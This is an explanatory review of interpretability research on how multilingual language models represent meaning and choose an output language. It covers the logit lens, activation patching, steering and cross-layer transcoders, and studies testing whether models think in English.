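# Meaning, Language Selection and the English Hypothesis in Multilingual Language Models

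## How a multilingual model turns a prompt into a word

A multilingual language model is a neural network that continues text in many languages. Most such models learned mainly from English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Such models still work well in many other languages, and a popular explanation is that they work in English internally and translate at the end. Researchers can test this on an open model because they can record every number the network computes on its way to a word, change any of them, and see how this affects the word. This field, called mechanistic interpretability, has produced a fairly detailed account of how models handle meaning and language, but researchers disagree a good deal about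 the role of English.

One small prompt is enough to introduce the machinery:

> Le contraire de "petit" est "

The prompt is a French sentence about the opposite of "small" that breaks off after an opening quotation mark. A good model continues with *grand*. A model could instead get the meaning wrong (*chaud*, "hot") or the language wrong (*big*), and much of what follows is about how separate those two failures are. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced prompts of this kind in English, French and Chinese through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

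### From text to probabilities

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Llama 2). A common short word may be a single token, while a longer one is split into several. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "contraire" is split into several tokens, which the model then has to put back together.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 model and 8,192 in the largest. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. No layer replaces a vector outright. It computes a change and adds it:

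$$v_i^{\text{new}} = v_i + \Delta(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer, $v_i^{\text{new}}$ is that vector as it leaves, and $\Delta$ is the change the layer computes from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. Each layer computes a different $\Delta$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. (A transformer is the network design behind most current language models.) A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information within one position.

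In the example, the information needed to predict the next word must reach the last position, the opening quotation mark. The vector there initially represents only the mark. Attention must add the information that the task is to give an opposite, that the given word is "petit" and that the text is French. Because layers only add to the stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it. Different directions in the same vector can hold different information without interfering with each other, so one vector could hold both "large" and "French", though experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

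After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix $U$, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the final vector, number by number, and adding up the products gives that token's score, its logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

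An invented case with two numbers per vector and two candidate words makes this concrete. Let the first number measure how strongly the state carries the meaning "large", and the second how strongly it carries "French", with negative values for English. Give *grand* the row (1, 1) and *big* the row (1.2, −1). If the final state is (3, 1), *grand* scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and *big* scores 3 × 1.2 − 1 × 1 = 2.6. The exponentials are about 54.6 and 13.5, so *grand* gets 80% and *big* 20%. The model appends *grand* to the prompt and runs again for the next token. (Real models also rescale the vector before this step, which the sketch leaves out.)

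### Reading a state

The unembedding normally runs once, at the end. But vectors have the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can apply it early to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and named the method the logit lens. The middle layers often gave sensible guesses. The post suggests this may be because each layer adds to what is already there and training favours many small changes over one big one, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer.

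Suppose that halfway through the stack the toy state is (3, 0), which encodes the meaning "large" but not yet a language. The lens gives *grand* a score of 3 and *big* a score of 3.6, so *big* is the more likely word, at 65%. The state contains no English, since its second number is zero. *Big* scores higher because its row has a slightly larger weight on "large". Wendler and colleagues found many English words when they applied the lens to Llama 2. Such words fit equally well with a model that passes through English words and with one that holds a language-free concept somewhat closer to English words than to French ones.

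The lens also misses any part of a state that is orthogonal to every row of $U$. That part contributes nothing to any score, though later layers may depend on it, as Wendler and colleagues note about their own results. Early layers are a particular problem because their states are not trained to fit the final readout. For that reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script, uses the lens only on the last ten layers. It takes the results as a sign that information is decodable there, without inferring a cause. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to produce plausible words on some models, including the multilingual model BLOOM.

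The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer so that the early readout matches the model's final prediction. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it can hide the language of a middle state. A correction that has learned to produce the final French word will produce it even if the middle state was English, which is why Wendler and colleagues used the plain version. A fitted lens's output can also depend on the language of the texts used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tests the Jacobian lens, which estimates from sample texts how later layers will transform a state. On Ministral-3-8B, a small multilingual model, lenses fitted on English and Chinese texts gave different top tokens for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Refitting on fresh texts in the same language changed the top token for only 1–10%. On 39 of 80 prompts for a Qwen model, the English-fitted lens gave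 a word in Latin script and the Chinese-fitted lens gave one in Chinese script from the same internal state. This split became rarer with more fitting texts, but any claim about a model's inner language that rests on a fitted lens should still be reported with the language of those texts.

### Changing a state

The findings so far are observational. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes observational methods, which show what a model represents, from interventional methods, which show what it uses. A state can contain a legible *big* that no later layer uses. To find out whether *big* affects the output, researchers have to alter it and see whether the output changes.

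In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a source prompt, saves the vector at some layer and position, then runs the model on a target prompt and overwrites the corresponding vector with the saved one. The choice of source determines what the experiment tests. If the target is the French request for the opposite of "petit", a French request for the opposite of "chaud" differs only in the concept, and an English request for the opposite of "small" differs only in the language. If patching in a vector from the English run changes the output from *grand* to *big*, that vector carried the output language and the later layers used it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the same choice with a sentence about the Colosseum, which a researcher can patch from its Italian translation or from an English sentence about the Louvre.

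A patch that restores a behaviour shows that the copied state was sufficient for it. To test whether the state was also necessary, the researcher does the reverse and copies a state from a run without the behaviour into one that has it. The two tests can give different results. If two components each signal "French" and either is enough to produce *grand*, corrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it has no role. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where other components compensated for about 70% of the effect lost by disrupting one. Patching also cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common, and its results hold only for the prompts tested.

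*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both lens readings and patching on the same multilingual prompts. The layers at which words of a given language or script gain probability in the lens mostly match the layers at which patches begin to take effect, and this agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the state and leaves the rest unchanged. In the toy case, adding (0, −2) to the final state (3, 1) gives (3, −1), which raises the probability of *big* from 20% to 93% without changing the meaning. A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can control the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, because adding a large enough vector may produce a state that no real text would. When Lindsey and colleagues steered Claude 3.5 Haiku from giving an opposite to giving a synonym, they used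 six times the natural activity, and the output flipped only at about four times that activity. Position also mattered in their experiment on rhyming couplets, where steering the model towards a different rhyme word worked only at the line break before the second line.

### Features

Steering requires a direction, and single neurons are poor candidates because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look for better candidates with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state from a small number of active components out of a very large set. These components are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning. For example, one may be active on words for smallness in any language, and another on French quotation marks.

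An autoencoder describes what a state contains. A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored as a tool for tracing computation, imitates a step between states: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again with few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder, whose features take input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

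$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ turns the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ into feature activities $a^{\ell}$, and JumpReLU sets those below a threshold to zero. The decoder matrices $W_{dec}$ turn the activities of all layers up to $\ell$ into $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, an approximation of the MLP's output. Training penalises errors in the approximation and, separately, the amount of feature activity. Researchers can then use the features to draw an attribution graph, which shows which features raised or lowered which others as the model produced *grand*.

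The graph describes only a rough imitation of the model, though. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the original's next token on 50% of test prompts, excluding the easy ones. Their graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they leave out why attention moved information from one position to another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by altering features in the real model. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

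*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more specific problem. In a toy model whose workings were known, cross-layer transcoders represented a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same output, and the penalty on feature activity could encourage this. A path from "petit" through an English word to *grand* would be such a chain. A graph that shows no English step is therefore weaker evidence against one than it appears.

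### Shared meaning, English and competition

The idea that a multilingual model thinks in English and sometimes fails to translate combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The idea is tempting because it seems to explain some typical findings: the lens shows *big* in the middle layers, a concept copied from an English prompt works in a French one, and the model occasionally writes *big* in a French sentence.

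On the shared-meaning view, whatever represents "large" inside the model plays the same role in a French, English or Chinese prompt. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives one exact form this could take, in which the state is a sum $z_C + z_\ell$ of a concept part and a language part at right angles, so that either can change while the other stays the same. On the rival view, every concept is entangled with a language, and the model learns a separate conversion for each pair of languages. Shared meaning does not require a lean toward English. If *big* had the row (1, −1) in the toy case, the state (3, 0) would score both words at 3, and the meaning would be shared with no lean. Shared meaning does not require English in the training data either. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues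 (2026) trained a small model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and its middle layers were still full of features common to all four.

According to the English hypothesis, the model works in English, or in a form closer to English than to other languages. The weights of 1.2 and 1 in the toy case illustrate the second, milder version. That version requires a form shared between languages, but the usual evidence for it could appear without one. Suppose the French and English prompts put "large" in different directions of the vector, so that neither state would work in the other's place. The row for *big* could still have a larger weight than the row for *grand* in both directions, and the lens would show *big* both times.

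The competition claim concerns what happens when the meaning route, the steps that settle what to say, and the language-selection route, the steps that settle which language to say it in, favour different words. Write $L$ for the strength of "large" and $F$ for the strength of "French". In the toy case, *grand* leads *big* by $2F - 0.2L$. With $F$ fixed at 1, a stronger grasp of the meaning shrinks the lead, and once $L$ passes 10 the model writes *big*. A lean towards English can therefore produce competition, but it need not. If $F$ always grew to a third of $L$, the lead would be about $0.47L$ and *grand* would win every time. With equal weights on "large", the lead is $2F$ whatever the value of $L$, and the effects of the two routes simply add up. Competition can also arise without a general lean towards English, if "large" favours the English word and "cheese" the French one, so that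 slips occur in both directions. It does not require shared meaning either, since a store of English word pairs that no other language uses could push *big* into a French sentence against the language signal.

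## Whether models represent meaning apart from any language

### Two senses of "language-agnostic"

Researchers who call a model's concepts language-agnostic can mean either of two things, one much better supported than the other. In the strong sense, the state for every concept $C$ in every language $\ell$ is exactly the sum that Dumas and colleagues describe, $z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$. This rules out any nonzero leftover $e_{C,\ell}$ that comes from neither the general concept nor the language in general. One clear case of a concept whose French state contains such a leftover would therefore refute the strong sense as a universal claim.

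The weaker sense asks only for substantial overlap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, give a version that researchers can test on any model. Let $M(w)$ be a middle-layer state for a text $w$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are translations of each other, and $u$ is an unrelated text in the same language as $w_2$, then

$$\mathrm{sim}(M(w_1), M(w_2)) > \mathrm{sim}(M(w_1), M(u))$$

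In the weaker sense, a model's representation of a Chinese sentence should be closer to that of its English translation than to that of an unrelated English sentence, even if much of the representation is not shared between the languages. This claim would be refuted if translations were no closer than unrelated sentences, or if the components that respond to "large" in French and in English coincided no more often than chance. Because this test is easy to pass, the size of the overlap and whether the model uses it also matter.

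### Swapping concepts and languages

Dumas and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 2 7B. Each prompt gives five word translations as examples and leaves a sixth for the model to complete. For example, the target prompt has the model translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese, and the source prompt has it translate the German word for "book" into Italian. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, and measured the probability of four answers: "lemon" or "book", in Chinese or Italian. They used 200 pairs of prompts, covering 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts, all nouns for things one can draw. To avoid false successes, they accepted every translation in the multilingual dictionary BabelNet and dropped pairs whose possible answers began with the same token.

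| Layer of the patch | Answer the model favours | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| about 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian (*limone*) | the language |
| about 16 onwards | "book" in Italian (*libro*) | the language and the concept |

Up to layer 11, the last position seems to hold no information about the particular translation. The researchers checked this with source prompts that had the same layout but paired random words in random languages, so no correct answer existed. Patching from those prompts did no harm up to layer 11 either. From layer 12 the state carries the instruction to write Italian, and a few layers later it also carries "book".

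The fourth answer, "book" in Chinese, never became likely, because no layer at this position holds the concept without the language. To get it, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position. They cut the source prompt off at the German word for "book", took the state at that word's last token, and pasted it over the French word for "lemon" from a chosen layer onwards. When the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, so this patch changed only the concept, whereas the first had changed only the language. With a later start, the patch fails because information about "lemon" has already reached the last position.

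Other researchers have narrowed both swaps, of meaning and of language, down to attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer that each copy their own kind of information. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies heads that copy the meaning of a word from earlier in the prompt. Patching their outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one makes the model translate the Spanish word into Chinese. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports the opposite swap in models that answer questions about images. The two runs used different images and asked questions in different languages. Copying the outputs of a set of "language heads" from the first run into the second made the model name what was in the second image in the language of the first question. This happened in 95.3% of cases for coloured shapes and 87.6% for a harder object-naming task.

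### Averaging a concept over languages

A successful swap does not yet show that the concept is shared, as Dumas and colleagues point out. Independent and entangled concepts, which they call H1 and H2, both predict the results so far:

- **H1:** the model works out the output language, identifies the concept, and then finds the word for that concept in that language.
- **H2:** the model identifies the output language, then the input language and the input word, and converts directly from one language to the other.

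Under H2, the researchers pasted in the German concept of a book, and the model then converted it from German to Chinese. H2 requires more of the model than H1 does. With ten languages, it needs ninety conversions, while H1 needs only ten ways of turning a concept into a word. But this is a weak argument against H2, since nobody knows how many conversions a large network has room for.

The test that separates them uses an average. The researchers ran several source prompts that all contained "book", with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. They averaged the states at the word and pasted the average over "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. Under H1 the average over $k$ prompts is

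$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging preserves the concept part in full. It also mixes the language parts, which should do little harm because the instruction to write Chinese comes from elsewhere in the prompt. If H2 holds instead, and each of five languages stores "book" in its own direction, the average contains each version at a fifth of its usual strength. Any one conversion then receives a weak input mixed with the other four languages' versions, so the probability of "book" in Chinese should fall.

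The probability of "book" in Chinese was higher with the concept averaged across languages than with a concept from a single prompt, for patches that began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. Averaging alone did not explain the gain, because the researchers saw no increase when they averaged over five different lists of examples for the same German-to-Italian pair. They found the same gain from mixing languages in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which Cohere trained specifically to be multilingual.

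This is good evidence against H2. Dumas and colleagues compare the average to a majority vote, in which languages that map the word to the right concept outvote those that map it less well. But if the concept part were identical in every language, no language would map the word better than another. The improvement is therefore also evidence against the strong sense, taken literally. Some leftover $e_{C,\ell}$ exists, and it is small or varied enough to average away.

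Later work identifies part of that leftover. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs drawn from 398 nouns, averaged over as many as 42 language pairs, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. They also checked the outputs by hand and found that some gains came from words with more than one meaning. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the averaged concept changed the English translation from "avocado" to "attorney", the answer in the dataset. The translation of the Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". In another case, the model copied the French *tour* into English unchanged without a patch, but wrote "tower" with the averaged concept. Such cases raise the score even though the model has only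 picked another sense or stopped copying, and has not become better at translating a given concept. Because the double meaning of *avocat* is a fact about French, a state that carries it contains more than a language-free concept.

Translation into a single word is also a narrow test, because a rough hint about the first token may be enough to pass it. Dumas and colleagues therefore pasted averaged concepts into a prompt for dictionary definitions. Llama 2 7B's definitions were about as close to BabelNet's as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer, as scored by a separate sentence-comparison model. States taken from translation prompts worked about as well as states taken from definition prompts, so the concept does not seem to be an artefact of one template. The strong sense is most likely to fail outright for concepts that belong to one language, such as the German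 *Waldeinsamkeit* (the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature), but the experiments did not cover these.

The language part is not perfectly tidy either. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied eight Germanic and Romance languages in three open models. For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they took the difference between the vocabulary vectors of a word and its translation, and averaged it over many words to get a direction such as "English to French". They then compared directions with an adjusted inner product,

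$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \gamma'$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vocabulary vectors. The adjustment discounts directions in which all vocabulary vectors vary a great deal. Most directions with no language in common came out nearly at right angles, and the exceptions followed kinship: the Italian-to-Portuguese direction, for example, partly separates French text from Spanish text. A male-to-female direction hardly separates them at all, which is what independence of concept and language would predict, although the researchers included only three non-linguistic concepts. They also warn that vectors with thousands of entries often look nearly perpendicular after such an adjustment, so the pattern of exceptions is more informative than the near-zeros. And the measurements concern the vocabulary vectors and the model's final states, so they say little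 directly about the middle layers where concepts seem to live.

### When the language arrives

Translation results contradict a common summary of this research, that a model first works out what to say and then chooses a language to say it in. At the last position of a Llama 2 prompt, the output language is in place several layers before the concept. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the stretch of layers where only the language changes is less pronounced, which suggests that the two computations overlap more in those models. The order is similar for whole sentences. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patches translation prompts and tracks the syntax, language and content of the next word. In one example, a patch at layer 14 makes the model produce an adjective where the target language would have one, but still in French. At layer 17 the word switches to Dutch, and its meaning changes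 only in later layers. The order was syntax, then language, then content in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, describe their result as the opposite of the translation result. They studied prompts such as "France's capital is", which contain a subject (France) and a relation (capital of) and call for an answer (Paris). They patched the last token's state from an English prompt into prompts in other languages, on two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM, and on mT5, which has a separate encoder for reading its input.

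Two of their set-ups show that the model determines the relation first, then the language, and then the answer. In one, the English prompt asks for France's capital and the Spanish prompt asks for France's official language. When the researchers patch the state from the English prompt into the Spanish one at certain middle layers, the model answers with the capital, in Spanish, so the state at those layers carries the relation but not yet the language. In the other set-up, both prompts ask for a capital, the English one of France and the Spanish one of Germany. Patching at somewhat later layers yields Germany's capital in English. The state now carries the language, but the model hasn't yet looked up the answer, since it still takes the country from the Spanish prompt.

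The two results conflict less than the wording suggests. In factual recall, the relation (the kind of thing the prompt asks for) comes before the language, and the answer comes after it, just as "book" does in the translation task. In a translation prompt, the output language is most of the task, since "put this into Italian" is the relation. Fierro and colleagues make a similar point when they interpret the last token's state as a function that the model then applies to the subject. On this reading, both experiments fit the same order, with the task first, then the language if the task does not already include it, then the answer.

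Even that order does not hold in mT5, where the relation and the language reach the last position at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5's decoder does not need to collect information in stages because it can attend to the final encoder states at every layer.

Representing which language to use is different from having found a word in it. The instruction to write Chinese, for example, can be present in the residual stream from the middle layers but have most of its effect near the end. The patching experiments locate this instruction, while the logit lens shows when it affects the words. Some lens results can therefore seem to show that the model chooses the language last. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to factual questions in Llama 2 7B. From about layer 12, the correct answer rises in the ranking both in English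 and in the language of the question, and the English version falls only after layer 28.

### Sentences, code and images

Most of the evidence so far comes from short prompts in rigid templates. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary text, running 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through Llama 2, Llama 3, BLOOM and the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation exceeded 0.8 in some models. Raw similarities are hard to interpret, so the researchers subtracted the similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other. A clear gap remained, and it was largest in the middle layers. It also appeared in BLOOM, although no single language dominates that model's training text.

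Wu and colleagues then tested whether models use the shared space. One experiment steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative text in Spanish and Chinese, using the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" or for their equivalents in the language of the text. They conclude that English steering words work about as well as native ones, but their figures are less convincing. In Spanish, the average sentiment score was 0.143 without steering, 0.159 with positive English steering and 0.139 with negative. In Chinese, the corresponding scores were 0.178, 0.179 and 0.161. Each shift is smaller than the standard deviation between random seeds, which was around 0.03. Positive steering with the Chinese word for "good" lowered the score to 0.153.

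Their experiments on code and images produced much larger effects. Python's `range` function accepts either an end point alone or a start and an end. The researchers subtracted the vocabulary vector for "end" from the one for "start" and added the result to Llama 2's state at layer 17. This turned up to 67% of 159 one-argument calls into two-argument calls. They also tested Chameleon, a model that processes images and text, on pictures made of two plain colours. They replaced the states for one colour with a vector based on the English word for a third. At the best layer, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one correctly in more than 80% of 48 cases. Requiring both answers was sensible, because a vector for "red" might simply make the model say "red" regardless of the image.

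The image result is more impressive than the `range` result, because Python is closer to English than Chinese is. Python borrows its vocabulary from English, and programmers often write "start" and "end" in code.

How much two languages share also depends on the model. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compares the concepts active in parallel English and Mandarin sentences with those in shuffled pairs, and concludes that sharing between such distant languages varies greatly with training and is not universal among language models. Size probably matters too, since Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model does. So even the weaker sense needs to be checked for each model and pair of languages.

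### How shared concepts form during training

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token and does not require *casa* and *house* to share a representation. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, propose that models develop shared representations because their capacity is limited. A model that lacks the capacity to store concepts separately for every language does better if it merges them. They traced this merging through copies of BLOOM saved at different points in training, mainly the version with 560 million parameters.

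For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they scored every MLP neuron separately in each language by how well its activity picked out sentences containing the concept. They then compared the languages' lists of the 500 best neurons. Early in training, the lists had little in common. By the end, any two languages shared about a sixth of their lists on average, far more than two random selections would. The overlap grew most in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Over the same period, a text's language became harder to identify from the model's hidden states. At step 1,000, a simple classifier could identify the language almost equally well from any layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy was 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and rose again only towards the output.

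The researchers also used these neurons to generate text. They found the 500 best neurons for a concept from Spanish sentences alone, set them to their typical values for that concept, and had BLOOM write without a prompt. At training step 10,000, the earthquake neurons produced mostly Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, the text was still about earthquakes but mostly in English, so the neurons had kept their meaning but were no longer tied to Spanish. Neurons found from Swahili text never produced Swahili.

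An overlap of one sixth is substantial and supports the weaker sense, but most of the listed neurons still differ for each pair of languages. The strong sense could still hold, because different neurons can write the same direction into the residual stream. But the components that produce the shared representations found by patching may not themselves be shared.

It is less certain that separate concepts come first. Körner and colleagues applied the averaged-concept test to 26 copies of EuroLLM saved during training and found that it already worked early on. For most language pairs, pasting in the averaged concept gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones. They also tried concepts taken from a task in which the model copied English words. If the model had started with English concepts and later merged those of other languages into them, the concepts from the copying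 task should have worked better than the multilingual average early in training. They did for English output, but for Chinese and Russian output they were no better than the average, and sometimes worse.

Timing may partly explain the disagreement. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if the saved copies are evenly spaced, about 150 billion tokens separate each one from the next. A brief stage of separate concepts could have ended before the first copy was saved. The studies also use different measures, since one counts neurons and the other looks at what a state can do.

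Körner and colleagues also show that languages can differ in how well they are connected to the shared concepts. The gain from patching was largest for English output, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. Rare words did worse under patching than common ones. Exact translations became more frequent in the last tenth of training, when the data included translations between many languages, not just to and from English.

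### Why answers still vary with the language of the question

Models often know a fact in one language but not in another. On its face this is a serious objection to a shared core of meaning, because if questions in Chinese and English activate the same concepts, one would expect a model to know the same facts in both languages. Wang and colleagues assembled 2,619 facts in 17 languages and measured how much a model's correct answers in one language overlap with those in another. For Llama 2 7B, the overlap was 89% between English and Spanish but 62% between English and Chinese. For BLOOM-560M, the overlap between English and Arabic was only 47%.

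They reply that the core often has the right answer but the model loses it in the last layers. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 answers with the Chinese word for Toronto, although the lens shows "Ottawa" in the upper-middle layers. On average across many such errors, the correct answer rises through the middle layers as it does in successful cases, but a wrong word in the target language overtakes it in the last layers. To test this explanation, the researchers fitted a linear map for each language from a late layer to the final one, using only questions that the model had answered correctly, and replaced the layers in between with this map. Accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in Llama 2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning on a similar number of examples gave 72.26% and 31.73%, respectively.

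The repair shows that the last layers cause some of the errors. But it recovers only about 15% of the missing accuracy in each model, and a better map might or might not recover more. The choice of errors also favours the explanation, because Wang and colleagues examined questions that the model gets right in English and wrong in another language, so the model certainly had the knowledge. Errors on facts that the model never learned would look different. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from word translation with 3 source and 36 target languages. It finds that a large share of the failures occur when a model converts a correct internal answer into the target language.

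A rival explanation is based on how often facts occur in the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that, within each language, a model recalls a fact more reliably the more often it occurred in the training text. For Russian, recall was nearly perfect once a fact had occurred more than a thousand times. If a fact learned in one language were freely available in all the others, its frequency in any particular language should probably matter less.

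Both explanations can be right, and neither requires separate concepts for each language. A model may have a single representation each of Canada, capital and Ottawa and still connect them more strongly when the question is in English. This is consistent with the order that Fierro and colleagues found, in which the wanted language is already in the model's state when it looks up the answer. They conclude that the subject and the relation are largely language-independent but the look-up is not. The claim that languages share concepts is therefore weaker than the claim that they share knowledge, and inconsistent factual answers across languages are evidence mainly against shared knowledge.

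Models' answers also vary by language on subjective tasks, such as giving advice or feedback. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared the values that three Claude models expressed in 309,815 conversations involving such tasks, divided about equally among 20 languages. The researchers labelled each reply for 339 values and reduced these to four axes, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different ideas of how good it is. Anthropic does not know the cause but suggests that the amount and type of training text in each language may play a part. The four axes account for only 15% of the variation in values. The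 Decoder, a news site about AI, adds that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in them.

A difference in warmth is easy to reconcile with the strong sense. If the state is $z_C + z_\ell$, later layers receive both parts, and the language part can affect tone as well as vocabulary. Differences in substance are harder to explain this way. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* on research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The models may have one concept of the event and give different answers about it to different audiences, or the concept itself may differ between the two languages. We can't tell which from the answers alone. A more direct test would be to average a politically loaded concept over several languages, as Dumas and colleagues did for books and lemons.

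## A traced example: the opposite of "small" in three languages

Patching moves a whole vector at a time, with everything the model holds at that position. Lindsey and colleagues worked at a finer grain. They used a cross-layer transcoder to break the MLP computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku into 30 million features, and traced which of them led to the answer in three prompts that mean the same thing:

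| Language | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | The opposite of "small" is " | *large* |
| French | Le contraire de "petit" est " | *grand* |
| Chinese | "小"的反义词是" | 大 ("big") |

### The steps of the circuit

To answer, the model needs an operation (give an antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. In the French prompt each starts from a different place:

1. **Operation.** The tokens "contr" and "aire" together activate features for the French word for "opposite". These lead to antonym features that are active in many languages, which appear in the middle layers at the last position, the opening quotation mark.
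2. **Operand.** On the token "petit", early features represent smallness in any language.
3. **Language.** In the first few layers at the last position, some features respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and others to the beginning of a French document.

Attention carries information forward from "petit" and combines the operand with the operation. The result is the concept of largeness, represented by features that again work across languages. Largeness and French then combine in late features that favour saying "large" in French, which raise the score of *grand*. In the Chinese prompt, Chinese features replace the French ones at the start and the end, and the middle is much the same.

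Researchers label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, then group by hand the features that seem to do the same job, so "antonym" in this account refers to several features. The simplified circuit also leaves out some weaker groups, including one that predicts a word for size without specifying which.

### How "small" turns into "large"

The original graphs showed a link from "small" to "large" but did not explain it, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that certain attention heads turn a word's meaning into its opposite. A 2024 post, *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, had already reported such heads in models of various sizes and designs. One of these heads writes something like "cold" when it attends to "hot", or "south" when it attends to "north". A model also needs a way to determine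 when to invert a meaning.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to the French prompt with a method that explains attention scores. A head's score for attending from one position to another is

$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the state at the position that collects information, $x_k$ is the state at the position it might collect from, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. If each state is roughly a sum of features, $x_q \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$ and $x_k \approx \sum_j b_j g_j$, with activities $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $f_i$ and $g_j$, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

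$$s \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j$$

(The full version also has terms for biases and for anything the features don't capture.) A researcher can sort these terms by size to see which pairs made the head attend.

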